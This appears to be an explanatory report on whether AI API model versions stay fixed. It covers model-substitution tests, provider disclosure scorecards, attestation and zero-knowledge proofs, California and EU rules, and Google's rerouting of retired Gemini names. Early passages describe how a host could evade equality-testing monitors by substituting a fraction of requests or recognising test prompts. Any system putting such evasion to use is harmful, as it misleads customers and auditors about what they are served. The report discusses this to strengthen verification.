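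A host can also avoid detection by sending only some requests to a substitute model. If it sends a fifth of them, model equality testing detects the substitution about as often as it raises a false alarm. A test of this kind with a few hundred replies would probably also have missed Anthropic's accidental routing bug, which sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in its worst hour. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test for checking resellers that also estimates what share of requests went to another model.

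A host could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot. Chauvin and colleagues note that a host caught doing this would be embarrassed, and they report no case of it. They did run into a technical obstacle on September 24, 2025, when requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models began to fail on OpenRouter, which makes one-token checks more expensive. OpenAI's own API still accepted such requests.

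For these reasons, a pass means only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which found resellers whose "GPT-5" did not match OpenAI's, gives the same warning about endpoints that passed its own tests. Stronger proof of which model is running requires the provider's cooperation.

A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because a detectable change may not matter. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between an endpoint's distance from the reference and its accuracy on coding problems. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) found almost no link between two measures of drift and accuracy on hard science questions. But the endpoints that had drifted most did worse on long tasks in a computer terminal, where an early mistake can ruin all the later steps.

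### Pinned snapshots tested months apart

The simplest check is to repeat an old experiment on the same snapshot. To interpret the result, an outsider needs to know how much results ordinarily vary between runs, which can be a lot. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Claude models judged the same pairs of answers repeatedly. On one test set, about 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts and 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's flipped between runs.

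One claim of a silent update is poorly supported. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` to judge another model's answers. A strong effect found in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight of the first June runs, and Liu concluded that the only plausible explanation was a silent model update. But the requests went through a reseller, not directly to OpenAI. When Liu repeated the experiment through a different reseller on June 27, the effect returned. A problem at the first reseller would explain this at least as well, and an effect of exactly zero looks more like a technical fault than new weights.

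Changes in chat products are also weak evidence about pinned models. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) questioned Claude Sonnet 5 daily through Anthropic's chat interface. On six days in September 2026, the model gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January, wrote longer comments and scored proposed reforms lower. Anthropic may have been serving a different model or configuration under that name. API users with a pinned identifier might not have noticed any change.

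Direct tests of pinned API models are rare. *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026) ran 164 programming problems on `gpt-5.4-2026-03-05` in spring 2026 and again in August, and found no strong evidence of drift. The model solved about 93% of the problems, and a pass rate is a coarse measure, so a modest change in behavior might not have shown up.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used a finer measure over a longer period. In September 2025, Facchini had `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` decide 5,400 times how much to invest in the same startup, varying the founder's name and university. Exactly a year later, Facchini sent the same prompts to the same snapshot. Founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received 0.47 standard deviations more money than others in the first round and 0.37 more in the second. An advantage for founders with French names in the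 first round had disappeared by the second.

The nine effects Facchini measured differed as a group between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), though none differed clearly by itself under the strictest test. Facchini repeated the experiment five weeks after the second round and detected no change, which makes ordinary variation a less likely explanation for the difference over the year. A shift this subtle could well have stayed below the alarm threshold of the 2025 monitoring study.

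The same experiment found a faster change at Anthropic. Between September and October 2026, the advantage for elite universities in replies from `claude-fable-5-1`, a fixed name under Anthropic's rules, grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations. That difference did pass the strictest test. Replies to identical requests also became more varied, and the model began to answer much faster partway through the October run, so the serving stack may have been responsible. But with only one repeat, it is hard to say how much this model normally varies between runs.

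Facchini can't say what changed in GPT-4.1 either. The 2025 program did not save the model name returned with each reply, and OpenAI's billing records no longer cover that period. The only evidence that the first 5,400 answers came from that snapshot is the code that requested it.

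## What do providers disclose about changes, and can anyone check it?

Facchini showed that GPT-4.1's replies had shifted over a year, but only OpenAI knows what it did in that time. Most providers publish changelogs and long safety reports, but *Silent Updates* found that none of the nine it examined lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the provider's safety report.

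### A scorecard for nine providers

*Silent Updates* (Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall, August 2026) scored OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 on 29 questions about versions, changelogs, retirement, safety reports, reproducibility and outside monitoring. Four further questions covered seven companies that host other developers' models, such as Amazon Bedrock and Together AI.

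One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether each score was justified by the evidence, which ran to more than 270 entries. This should have caught plain mistakes, but the co-author did not score the providers separately, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. Where every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for counterexamples before accepting the result.

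OpenAI got the most points, 23 out of 37, and Meta the fewest, 8. The totals are less informative than the individual counts, because a machine-readable changelog earns the same single point as a verifiable link between a provider's safety tests and its API.

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 of 9 |
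| Publishes numerical results from safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documents an identifier that developers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Has terms of service that leave room for outside benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot that its safety tests used | 1 of 9 |
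| Lets an outsider confirm that this snapshot is the one it serves | 0 of 9 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular versions | 0 of 9 |

Four providers include a version in the model name but do not document that developers can pin it. Chat products are even less transparent. Seven of the nine providers run one, and none of the seven states which dated snapshot its product is using at a given time. Only Mistral records chatbot changes in its developer changelog.

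A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, but the provider may well keep careful records internally. Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the researchers could check.

### From a safety report to a served version

If the wholesaler's insurer asks whether the model that reads the invoices passed its safety tests, the wholesaler would naturally look in the *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that the provider publishes at release. GPT-5's system card is 40 pages long and gives scores for several variants and many categories of harmful content.

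According to *Silent Updates*, the card calls the tested systems `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The wholesaler's logs contain dated names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and OpenAI does not specify in the card which dated snapshot produced the scores, so the insurer could only make a reasonable guess.

Naming the snapshot would not prove which model was tested, because the model name in an API reply is only OpenAI's claim. The insurer also can't tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policy applied to the tested system, because the policy covers the whole service.

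Anthropic comes closest to naming what it tested. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, it says it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed identifier. However, some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from any of several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores do not describe the model customers use.

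The finding that no provider allows outside confirmation depends on a strict reading of the question. In one place, Abraham and Bucknall ask only whether an outsider can match an API reply to a published evaluation using public information. Anthropic would arguably pass that test, because a reply from Claude Opus 4.7 leads fairly directly to the Opus 4.7 card. It fails because they also want proof that the served system is identical to the tested one. A missing label is a different problem from an unproven one, and a provider can fix it by adding one line of text.

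The same model can also behave differently when accessed through another company. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same GPT-5 snapshot may have different refusal rates on the two services.

### Terms of service that discourage testing

Outsiders can try to fill these gaps by testing endpoints themselves, as the monitoring projects do, but they must first accept the provider's terms. Cohere's terms prohibit using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. *Silent Updates* counts all six as restricting independent tests, because a provider could stretch a clause about competing products to cover benchmarking.

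That count is probably too harsh on the five. A university that checks a model for drift isn't building a rival product, and researchers have published plenty of tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. But a tester can't be sure how a provider will read the clause, and one who loses access can't repeat the measurement, which monitoring requires. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API under a clause of this kind, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. The case shows that providers do enforce these clauses, but OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how they would treat an academic.

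Cohere has the highest percentage score on the scorecard but also the most explicit ban on benchmarking. It scores slightly ahead of OpenAI because two questions about chatbots did not apply to Cohere. Among the hosts, Together AI's terms forbid "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal *safe harbor*, a rule that would protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or regulation. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period.

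### Hashes and published precision

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each model version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. A researcher who records the hash can request the same version later. *Silent Updates* calls this the strongest tool of its kind in the sample and concludes that an evaluator can verify that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the tested one.

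Replicate's customers can't verify a version's hash themselves, because that requires the hashed file, and they receive only replies and a string that Replicate supplies. The hash does remove any ambiguity about what the name refers to. If Replicate ran new weights under an old hash, the identifier would be false, whereas an alias can move without breaking a promise. A provider that keeps its weights secret could also publish a hash, since it reveals nothing useful about the model. An auditor with access to the provider's servers could then recompute it there.

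Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. For `gpt-oss-120b`, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it lists MXFP4, a format that uses about four bits per weight where many models use 16. Groq serves the same model without stating the precision, and none of the other five hosts publishes it either.

A host's published precision is a claim that outsiders can test the way Gao and colleagues tested Llama endpoints. If a host doesn't state its precision, an outsider who finds a mismatch will struggle to tell whether the host is using a lower-precision number format or a different model. Together AI's practice shows that hosts can publish such details.

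### Signed replies from secure hardware

*Attestation* would give customers evidence about what ran. The provider runs the model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. When the system starts, it commits to a specific set of weights and serving software, much as a hash does. The hardware then produces a report that ties this configuration to a signing key, and the system signs every reply with that key. The wholesaler could check the signature on an invoice reply and compare the report with the one from the day of the safety tests, without seeing the weights.

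Ristea and Mavroudis examine both attestation and the outside monitoring described earlier, and consider attestation stronger. Tuning a new version to pass a monitor's test prompts would not help a provider get past attestation, because the report depends on the configuration itself.

If Anthropic had signed its replies in this way when it had three bugs in August 2025, replies from the wrong servers would probably have carried a different report, and developers could have counted them. The sampling code released on August 26 would have produced a new report that day. Each report would have given developers a date to compare with their own complaints, though neither would have shown that anything was wrong.

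Attestation covers only what runs inside the protected environment. If a classifier outside it blocks an invoice for laboratory reagents, the attestation report stays the same. The provider must also set up the environment honestly, and the method fails if the provider controls the whole attestation system. Running it at commercial scale would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system. Ristea and Mavroudis note that no such key management system yet exists for AI.

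Attestation could also raise too many alarms. If OpenAI attested to everything its configuration codes cover, even a pinned snapshot might produce dozens of different reports in two months, and someone would have to work out which differences mattered.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information that makes it true. A provider could publish a hash $c$ of its weights and attach a proof to each reply. If $H$ is the hash function and $f_w(x)$ is the reply that weights $w$ give to request $x$ at fixed settings, the proof would establish that

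$$\text{the provider knows some } w \text{ such that } H(w) = c \ \text{ and } \ f_w(x) = y$$

where $y$ is the reply the customer received. The customer learns that the weights behind $c$ produced this reply and nothing else about them. A proof can also show that the provider kept to declared settings, such as a particular temperature. It doesn't cover a step that the statement leaves out, so a provider could still add a sentence to the system prompt unless $x$ includes the full text that reached the model.

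With a proof, the customer would no longer have to trust a chip or the people who set it up. But the provider has to turn the model's arithmetic into a form the proof system can handle, and generating the proof takes far more computing than generating the reply. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the technique as a subject of active research. For now it looks more suitable for an occasional audit than for 100 invoices a day.

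### California's rule on modified models

California's SB 53 requires some disclosure when a model changes, though it does not require providers to offer any of these proofs. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

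The report must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this roughly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A system card with this information is enough. Large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

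SB 53 requires each large developer to explain, in a published safety framework, how it decides when a model has been "substantially modified" and needs a new report. The law does not define the term itself. Ristea and Mavroudis summarize the law as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system, but the duty to justify applies to changes to the framework, not the model.

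Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) requires a further full assessment when a later version of a model is a substantial modification. To count as one, the version must have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google must believe that this could undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Google checks for such increases after each round of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after its main training. A version that only became worse at handling invoices would not meet the first condition.

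OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company uses to comply with SB 53, has no comparable test. Its closest statement is that OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. Similarly, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) says that xAI "may" run a smaller evaluation when it releases an updated model.

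Anthropic has called for a federal law requiring developers to update their system cards whenever they substantially modify a model. That would extend the duty beyond California, though "substantially modify" would still need a definition.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess that risk. A code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. *Silent Updates* finds that European rules, too, often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining them. The European Commission's guidelines give a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning.

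OpenAI says that, under the code, it updates a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". This could happen if further post-training changes the model's capabilities, if OpenAI connects the model to its systems in a riskier way, or if there is a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether an update is due. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

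### Would a moved alias or a serving change count?

Moving an alias between two snapshots that are already on sale almost certainly would not require a new report in California, since the developer releases nothing new. If OpenAI put an unreleased model behind `chat-latest`, whether it had to publish a report would depend on how much that model differed from the last one. A repeat of the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not meet a test like Google's, because the update changed the model's manner more than its capabilities.

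Most changes to the serving stack would probably not count either. SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, and a new router or sampling default doesn't change the trained model. The most likely exception is removing a safeguard. If a provider switched off a classifier that its risk assessment relied on, it would seem to need an updated report under OpenAI's reading of the EU code. In California, a large developer that did this might also be breaking its duty to comply with its own published framework.

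Even if a change required a report under SB 53, the report would do little for the wholesaler. The developer could publish it on the day of release and wouldn't have to mention that replies now begin with a courteous sentence.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers. A large enough change in a model's capabilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation. A measurable drift in behavior under an unchanged model name, such as replies that fit a required format less often, would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a classifier or the router would require a dated log entry, even if no one had noticed an effect.

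Only the drift trigger addresses the invoice program's problem, but it is also the hardest to set. The proposed thresholds are only illustrations, and a provider could keep its scores steady on the official test prompts while behavior changed on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some of them secret, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. They also expect providers to resist the extra cost and the loss of flexibility. Keeping the log would be much easier for a provider, since it records what engineers did and requires no judgment about whether replies got worse. With such a log, developers might have connected their complaints of August 29, 2025 with that day's traffic change at Anthropic.

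## How long does a version last, and what happens when it is retired?

Providers eventually retire pinned versions, even those they have never changed. Most OpenAI and Anthropic versions with known end dates last between one and two and a half years. Google has retired some of its recent models much sooner. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and stopped serving it through the Gemini API eight weeks later. Google then sent requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash rather than letting them fail.

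### How much notice each provider promises

As of November 2026, how much notice OpenAI gives before shutting down a model depends on the type of model. Generally available models get at least six months. Image models and specialized variants, such as those for chat, coding or deep research, get at least three. Preview models can get much less, "such as 2 weeks". OpenAI can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. GPT-5 got exactly six months, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three. OpenAI also lets some customers pay for dedicated capacity that keeps a model running after its public shutdown.

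Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, exactly one year after release for the newest ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, will retire "not sooner than September 22, 2027". A model can stay available after that date. The date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on October 15, 2026, and in early December the model was still active with no retirement announced.

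Google promises no minimum notice before it shuts down stable models on the Gemini API. Google's *Gemini deprecations*, in a version from June 1, 2026, lists the earliest possible shutdown dates and says Google will communicate the exact date "with advance notice", but does not specify how much. On June 15, 2026, Google announced that three stable video models would shut down on June 30, 15 days later.

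Google says it gives at least two weeks' notice before retiring a preview model, but it gave only 11 days for `gemini-3-pro-preview`, from February 26 to March 9, 2026. Google also used to promise to email developers two weeks before a "latest" name moved to a different model. Since July 20, 2026, that promise has covered only moves that involve breaking changes, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs*, a log of edits to Google's documentation.

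Google Cloud has a separate rule for the same models. In May 2026, it told customers that it announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date. It didn't commit to a minimum notice period either.

### Service lives

The table gives the service life and notice period of twelve versions, calculated from the providers' own dates. Service life runs from the date in the model's name, or from the model's release if the name has no date. If Google reroutes a name to another model, service life ends when the rerouting starts.

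| Version | Released | Withdrawn or due | Service life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `claude-3-haiku-20240307` | March 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219` | February 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| `claude-opus-4-1-20250805` | August 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | September 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
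| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | August 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |
| `o3-2025-04-16` | April 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 months | 183 days |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | August 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` | November 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 months | 182 days |
| `gemini-2.0-flash` | February 2025 | June 1, 2026 | 16 months | 103 days |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | June 2025 | December 1, 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
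| `gemini-3.5-flash` | May 2026 | October 8, 2026 | 5 months | None in the changelog |
| `gemini-4-argon` | October 2026 | December 15, 2026 | 2 months | 14 days |

(The date in a Claude name can be a few weeks before the release, so the true service lives of some Claude models are slightly shorter.)

Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but this kind of list would make recent releases look short-lived even if nothing had changed. It includes only versions whose end date is already known, so it leaves out recent models that will run for years. For example, OpenAI's list includes `gpt-5.4-nano`, which came out in March 2026 and ends after about 12 months. The full-size GPT-5.4 from the same month has no end date, so its lifetime is still unknown.

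This problem affects Anthropic's record least, because only one of its seven snapshots from 2025 (Haiku 4.5) still has no end date. The other six average 13 months, compared with 20 months for the four Claude snapshots from the first half of 2024. That is a real drop, but it is based on only ten models, and the two most recent, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, get slightly longer than the ones just before them. Anthropic's notice periods have also fallen to the minimum. It gave about six months' notice in January and June 2025, but only 60 to 62 days in all six announcements since December 2025.

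Google's model lifetimes have shortened more sharply, but the evidence covers even fewer models. Its 2.0 and 2.5 Flash models each ran for well over a year, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 4 Argon got five months, eight weeks and nine weeks. Google was often replacing models within weeks during that period, so these three may be a poor guide to how long the next ones will last.

### An error, or a different model

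When an OpenAI or Anthropic model reaches its retirement date, requests for it fail. Anthropic's API returns a 404 error labeled `not_found_error`. Google similarly defines a shutdown as the point when a model is "completely turned off". On June 1, 2026, it told Gemini API developers that it had shut down the Gemini 2.0 models.

In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for retired stable Gemini API models to newer models, so the old names kept working.

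| Name in the request | Model that answers | From |
|---|---|---|
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | `gemini-3.6-flash` | October 8, 2026 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | October 8, 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | `gemini-3.8-flash` | December 1, 2026 |
| `gemini-2.5-flash` | `gemini-3.5-flash-lite` | December 1, 2026 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | `gemini-4-carbon` | December 15, 2026 |

Google's changelog confirms the two October cases. It records the deprecation and the rerouting in the same entry, with no earlier warning, although Google may have emailed customers beforehand. Google had been using `gemini-3.5-flash` that summer as its example of a stable model for production use. As late as June 1, the model had no announced shutdown date.

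The details of the December cases come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's changelog entries. On November 2, Google gave 29 days' notice that it would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash. On December 1, it gave two weeks' notice that it would retire Argon.

Google had rerouted preview models before. In June 2025, it redirected two dated names, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` and `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, to the stable `gemini-2.5-pro`. A developer who had pinned the March preview by its date then got a model released in June. Google shut down the dated names in December 2025. It also pointed `gemini-3-pro-preview` at its successor in March 2026. ModelsLab, a company that sells access to AI models, reported that calls to the old name began failing on the day of the change, but Google's changelog is the better source for what Google did. ModelsLab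 also reported that developers who switched to the successor met server errors and long delays, which could explain some of the failures.

A reroute can be harmless. On November 6, 2026, Google redirected `gemini-embedding-2-preview`, which turns text into lists of numbers for use in search, to the finished version of the same model. The price and request format stayed the same, and the new numbers were compatible with those customers had already stored.

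### Planning around the Gemini 2.5 dates

Developers who used Gemini 2.5 had to follow several changes of plan. In June 2026, Google listed October 16 as the earliest shutdown date for the 2.5 models. It removed that date on August 3, according to Tech Dev Notes. On September 18, Google restricted the models to customers who had actively used them before, and explained that this would preserve capacity. It added that the models "are not deprecated and will continue to be served until further notice". The further notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash came 45 days later. (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is still available.)

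Google's September statement was true at the time, and "until further notice" is not a commitment to any length of time. But a wholesaler who read "not deprecated" and put off testing a replacement would have had four weeks in November to test one.

Following Google's advice early did not guarantee stability either. In June, Google recommended `gemini-3.5-flash` as the replacement for `gemini-2.5-flash`. A developer who switched immediately would have been moved to another model on October 8, when Google rerouted `gemini-3.5-flash`. A developer who ignored the advice would have kept the old model until December 1, nearly eight weeks later. The suggested replacement for 2.5 Pro also changed, from `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` in June to `gemini-3.8-flash` in November, so tests of the June candidate would not have covered the model now in use.

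Google bills rerouted requests at the new model's rates. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an archived record of the model, lists its last price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens. Since December 1, customers who still request Gemini 2.5 Pro have paid Gemini 3.8 Flash rates.

Argon and its replacement, Carbon, both cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, but the bill can still rise. Google warns that Carbon may use more thinking tokens, which count as output. Suppose Argon uses 400 thinking tokens and 100 tokens of JSON on each invoice, so the output costs 1 cent. If Carbon uses 900 thinking tokens and writes the same JSON, the output costs 2 cents. Thinking tokens also count toward the length limit, as they do for Claude, so a limit of 800 tokens would be enough for Argon but would stop Carbon before it wrote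 any JSON. Google advises developers to check this limit, the thinking level and their timeouts before December 15.

### Why a failed request is easier to notice

If the wholesaler misses the emails about a retirement and requests to the model return a 404 error, the program stops reading invoices. Someone notices, probably within a day, and the developer finds the cause in the log. Payments go out late, which may cost money, but the program does not pay the wrong amounts.

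After a reroute, the program continues to get replies. Anyone who read the announcement knows that a different model is writing them. For anyone who missed it, the reroute is a silent change in practice, and it comes with new weights, which pinning was supposed to rule out. An error ends the service but keeps the promise of same weights, whereas rerouting keeps the name working and breaks that promise. (Google's version of the promise was weak to begin with.)

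How much the replies change depends on the pair of models. Yu and colleagues tested one of the October pairs, Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, and found that 2.3% of their search grades went from right to wrong with the same prompt. If invoices behaved like search grades, which they may not, the new model would misread about two of the wholesaler's 100 daily invoices that the old one read correctly. Those errors would be hard to notice day to day but would be enough to cause trouble by the end of a month.

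The two Gemini 2.5 reroutes are riskier because they cross generations. Google lists several breaking changes between Gemini 2.5 and the models that replaced it. The new models use a different setting to control how much they think, apply stricter checks when a program uses tools, and no longer support sampling settings such as temperature. They also don't let the developer write the start of the model's reply, which some programs do to force JSON by supplying the opening bracket. A program that relies on the old behavior could still get an error, or run with the setting ignored. Programs with the simplest requests are the most likely to keep running without a visible problem.

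Rerouting can be a reasonable way to keep a service running. If a shop's customer-service assistant would otherwise stop working on a Saturday, a slightly different model is better than none, and most customers would never know. For a program that pays bills without anyone checking, an error may be better than a different model, but Google does not offer developers that choice in any of these announcements.

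Developers can also create the same problem themselves. If their fallback code switches to another model whenever a request fails, it will also switch when a version is retired, possibly without anyone noticing. The code should at least alert someone when it switches.

### Other hosts keep other dates

A retirement date applies to a particular platform. Anthropic's dates cover its own API and the cloud services it operates, including Microsoft Foundry. Amazon sets its own schedule for Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages on Google Cloud. Anthropic tells cloud customers to look up which dates apply to them rather than rely on an email.

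Some hosts keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 on October 28, 2025 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on February 19, 2026. Snowflake, a data company whose customers can call language models from its platform, withdrew Sonnet 3.5 on March 31, 2026 and planned to withdraw Sonnet 3.7 on April 28, according to its *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026). Its customers therefore got about five extra months with Sonnet 3.5 and two with Sonnet 3.7. Calls to either model fail after Snowflake's withdrawal dates.

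Other services drop a model before its developer retires it. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that it would remove Claude Opus 4.5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, on September 1, 2026, 143 days before Anthropic's retirement date. Copilot lost Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day, though Anthropic has promised to keep that model until at least February 5, 2027.

An intermediary can replace a model that its maker has not yet withdrawn. Retell AI, which runs voice agents for other businesses, moved every agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Flash on May 2, to avoid an outage when Google shut the model down. The company warned in a thread on its forum, *Why gemini 2.5 flash is removed?*, that prompts tuned for the old model might need adjusting. A customer replied that Google had postponed the shutdown by five or six months. Google kept the model running until December 1, seven months after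 Retell's customers lost it.

Requests for the same model name also seem to have reached different weights depending on which of Google's two platforms received them. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed `gemini-3.5-flash` and `gemini-3.7-flash` as supported models on November 16, 2026, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had started to reroute both names.

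Google Cloud's dates have also been hard to follow. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer with a family wellness app asked which date was right, because Google's email gave October 20, 2026 and its documentation gave October 16. The email described the change as a move to "Extended Lifecycle Access". The customer's harder problem was that the app's data had to stay in Canada, and the recommended replacements seemed to run only in the US, in the EU or on a global service. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in its Canadian region on November 9, after both dates had passed.

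### Fine-tuned models end with their base

A fine-tuned model is a provider's model with extra training on a customer's own examples. The wholesaler might train one on a few thousand past invoices. A fine-tuned model still runs on the provider's base model, and when OpenAI shuts down a base model, it shuts down every fine-tuned version on the same day. The customer then has to repeat the training on a newer base model, which made this by far the largest kind of migration in Kim's sample.

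OpenAI is phasing out the option to repeat the training. In May 2026, it closed self-service fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not called a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. A wholesaler with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would lose it on January 14, eight days after new training ends, and would then have to get the same results from a prompt or train a model somewhere else.

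Google Cloud still offers fine-tuning and added Gemini 3.8 Flash in November, but a new base model may not support everything the old one did. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer described submitting requests in batches to a fine-tuned 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to the documentation at the time, tuned versions of Gemini 3 and later models could not run in batches. The developer also could not tell how long the old model would last, because the Gemini API's documentation listed no shutdown date for it while Google Cloud's gave October 20, 2026.

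### Reading the retirement date automatically

OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a model when it announces that model's retirement, and Anthropic does the same for customers of its own API. An email can easily go to someone who has left the firm or who doesn't know which program uses the model. OpenAI therefore also publishes the date in a form that software can read. Its API can return a description of any model, and the description has an optional field called `shutdown_date`:

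```python
model = client.models.retrieve("gpt-5-2025-08-07")
print(getattr(model, "shutdown_date", None))
```

In early December 2026, this should print December 11. If the wholesaler's program ran the check every morning and sent a warning when a date first appeared, the developer would have had six months to replace GPT-5, regardless of who received the email. An empty field means only that OpenAI has not announced a date.

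Anthropic's closest equivalent is a downloadable report of how much each API key has used each model. Customers have to compare it with the published list of retirement dates by hand, but doing so can uncover an old, forgotten program. In January 2026, Google introduced a feature that shows the lifecycle stage and deprecation timeline of some of its models. Such a feature could not have helped much with Gemini 3.7 Flash if Google set the retirement date on the day it took effect.

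## What do developers and providers dispute about retirement?

Developers had asked OpenAI for something like the `shutdown_date` field. A thread on the OpenAI Developer Forum titled "Expose Model Deprecation Dates Through the API" was active in June 2026, and OpenAI had added the field by November. Other complaints about retirement remain open. Developers say that providers give too little notice, recommend replacements that are worse, more expensive or short-lived, and publish dates that contradict each other. The clearest case is OpenAI's announcement on October 14, 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in three months, although it promises at least six for generally available models. (Much of the evidence comes from forum posts, which show that a complaint exists but not how common it is.)

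### Three months instead of six

OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for previews, for specialized variants, and when "safety or compliance concerns" require it. These models are not previews or specialized variants, and OpenAI cited no safety or compliance concern. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that the announcement gave no reason. OpenAI had given six months' notice for two closely related models, GPT-4.1 nano and the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which it shut down on October 23. Unless it had a safety or compliance reason that it didn't disclose, OpenAI broke its own rule.

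Few developers protested on the forum, where a thread about the missing notice had 200 views and no replies by mid-November. But many of those affected may not know yet. Digital Matters warns website owners that a plugin or chatbot set up in 2024 or 2025 may still call GPT-4o mini, which shuts down on the same day. It also warns that the last few weeks before the shutdown fall over Christmas and New Year.

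OpenAI has also weakened its notice rule. In August 2026, the three-month notice period applied only to specialized variants, such as coding models. By mid-November, OpenAI had added image models to that group. It gave `gpt-image-1.5` six months' notice in June, but on November 10 it gave only three months' notice for `gpt-image-2`, whose snapshot dates from April 2026.

### Replacements that were not ready or did not last

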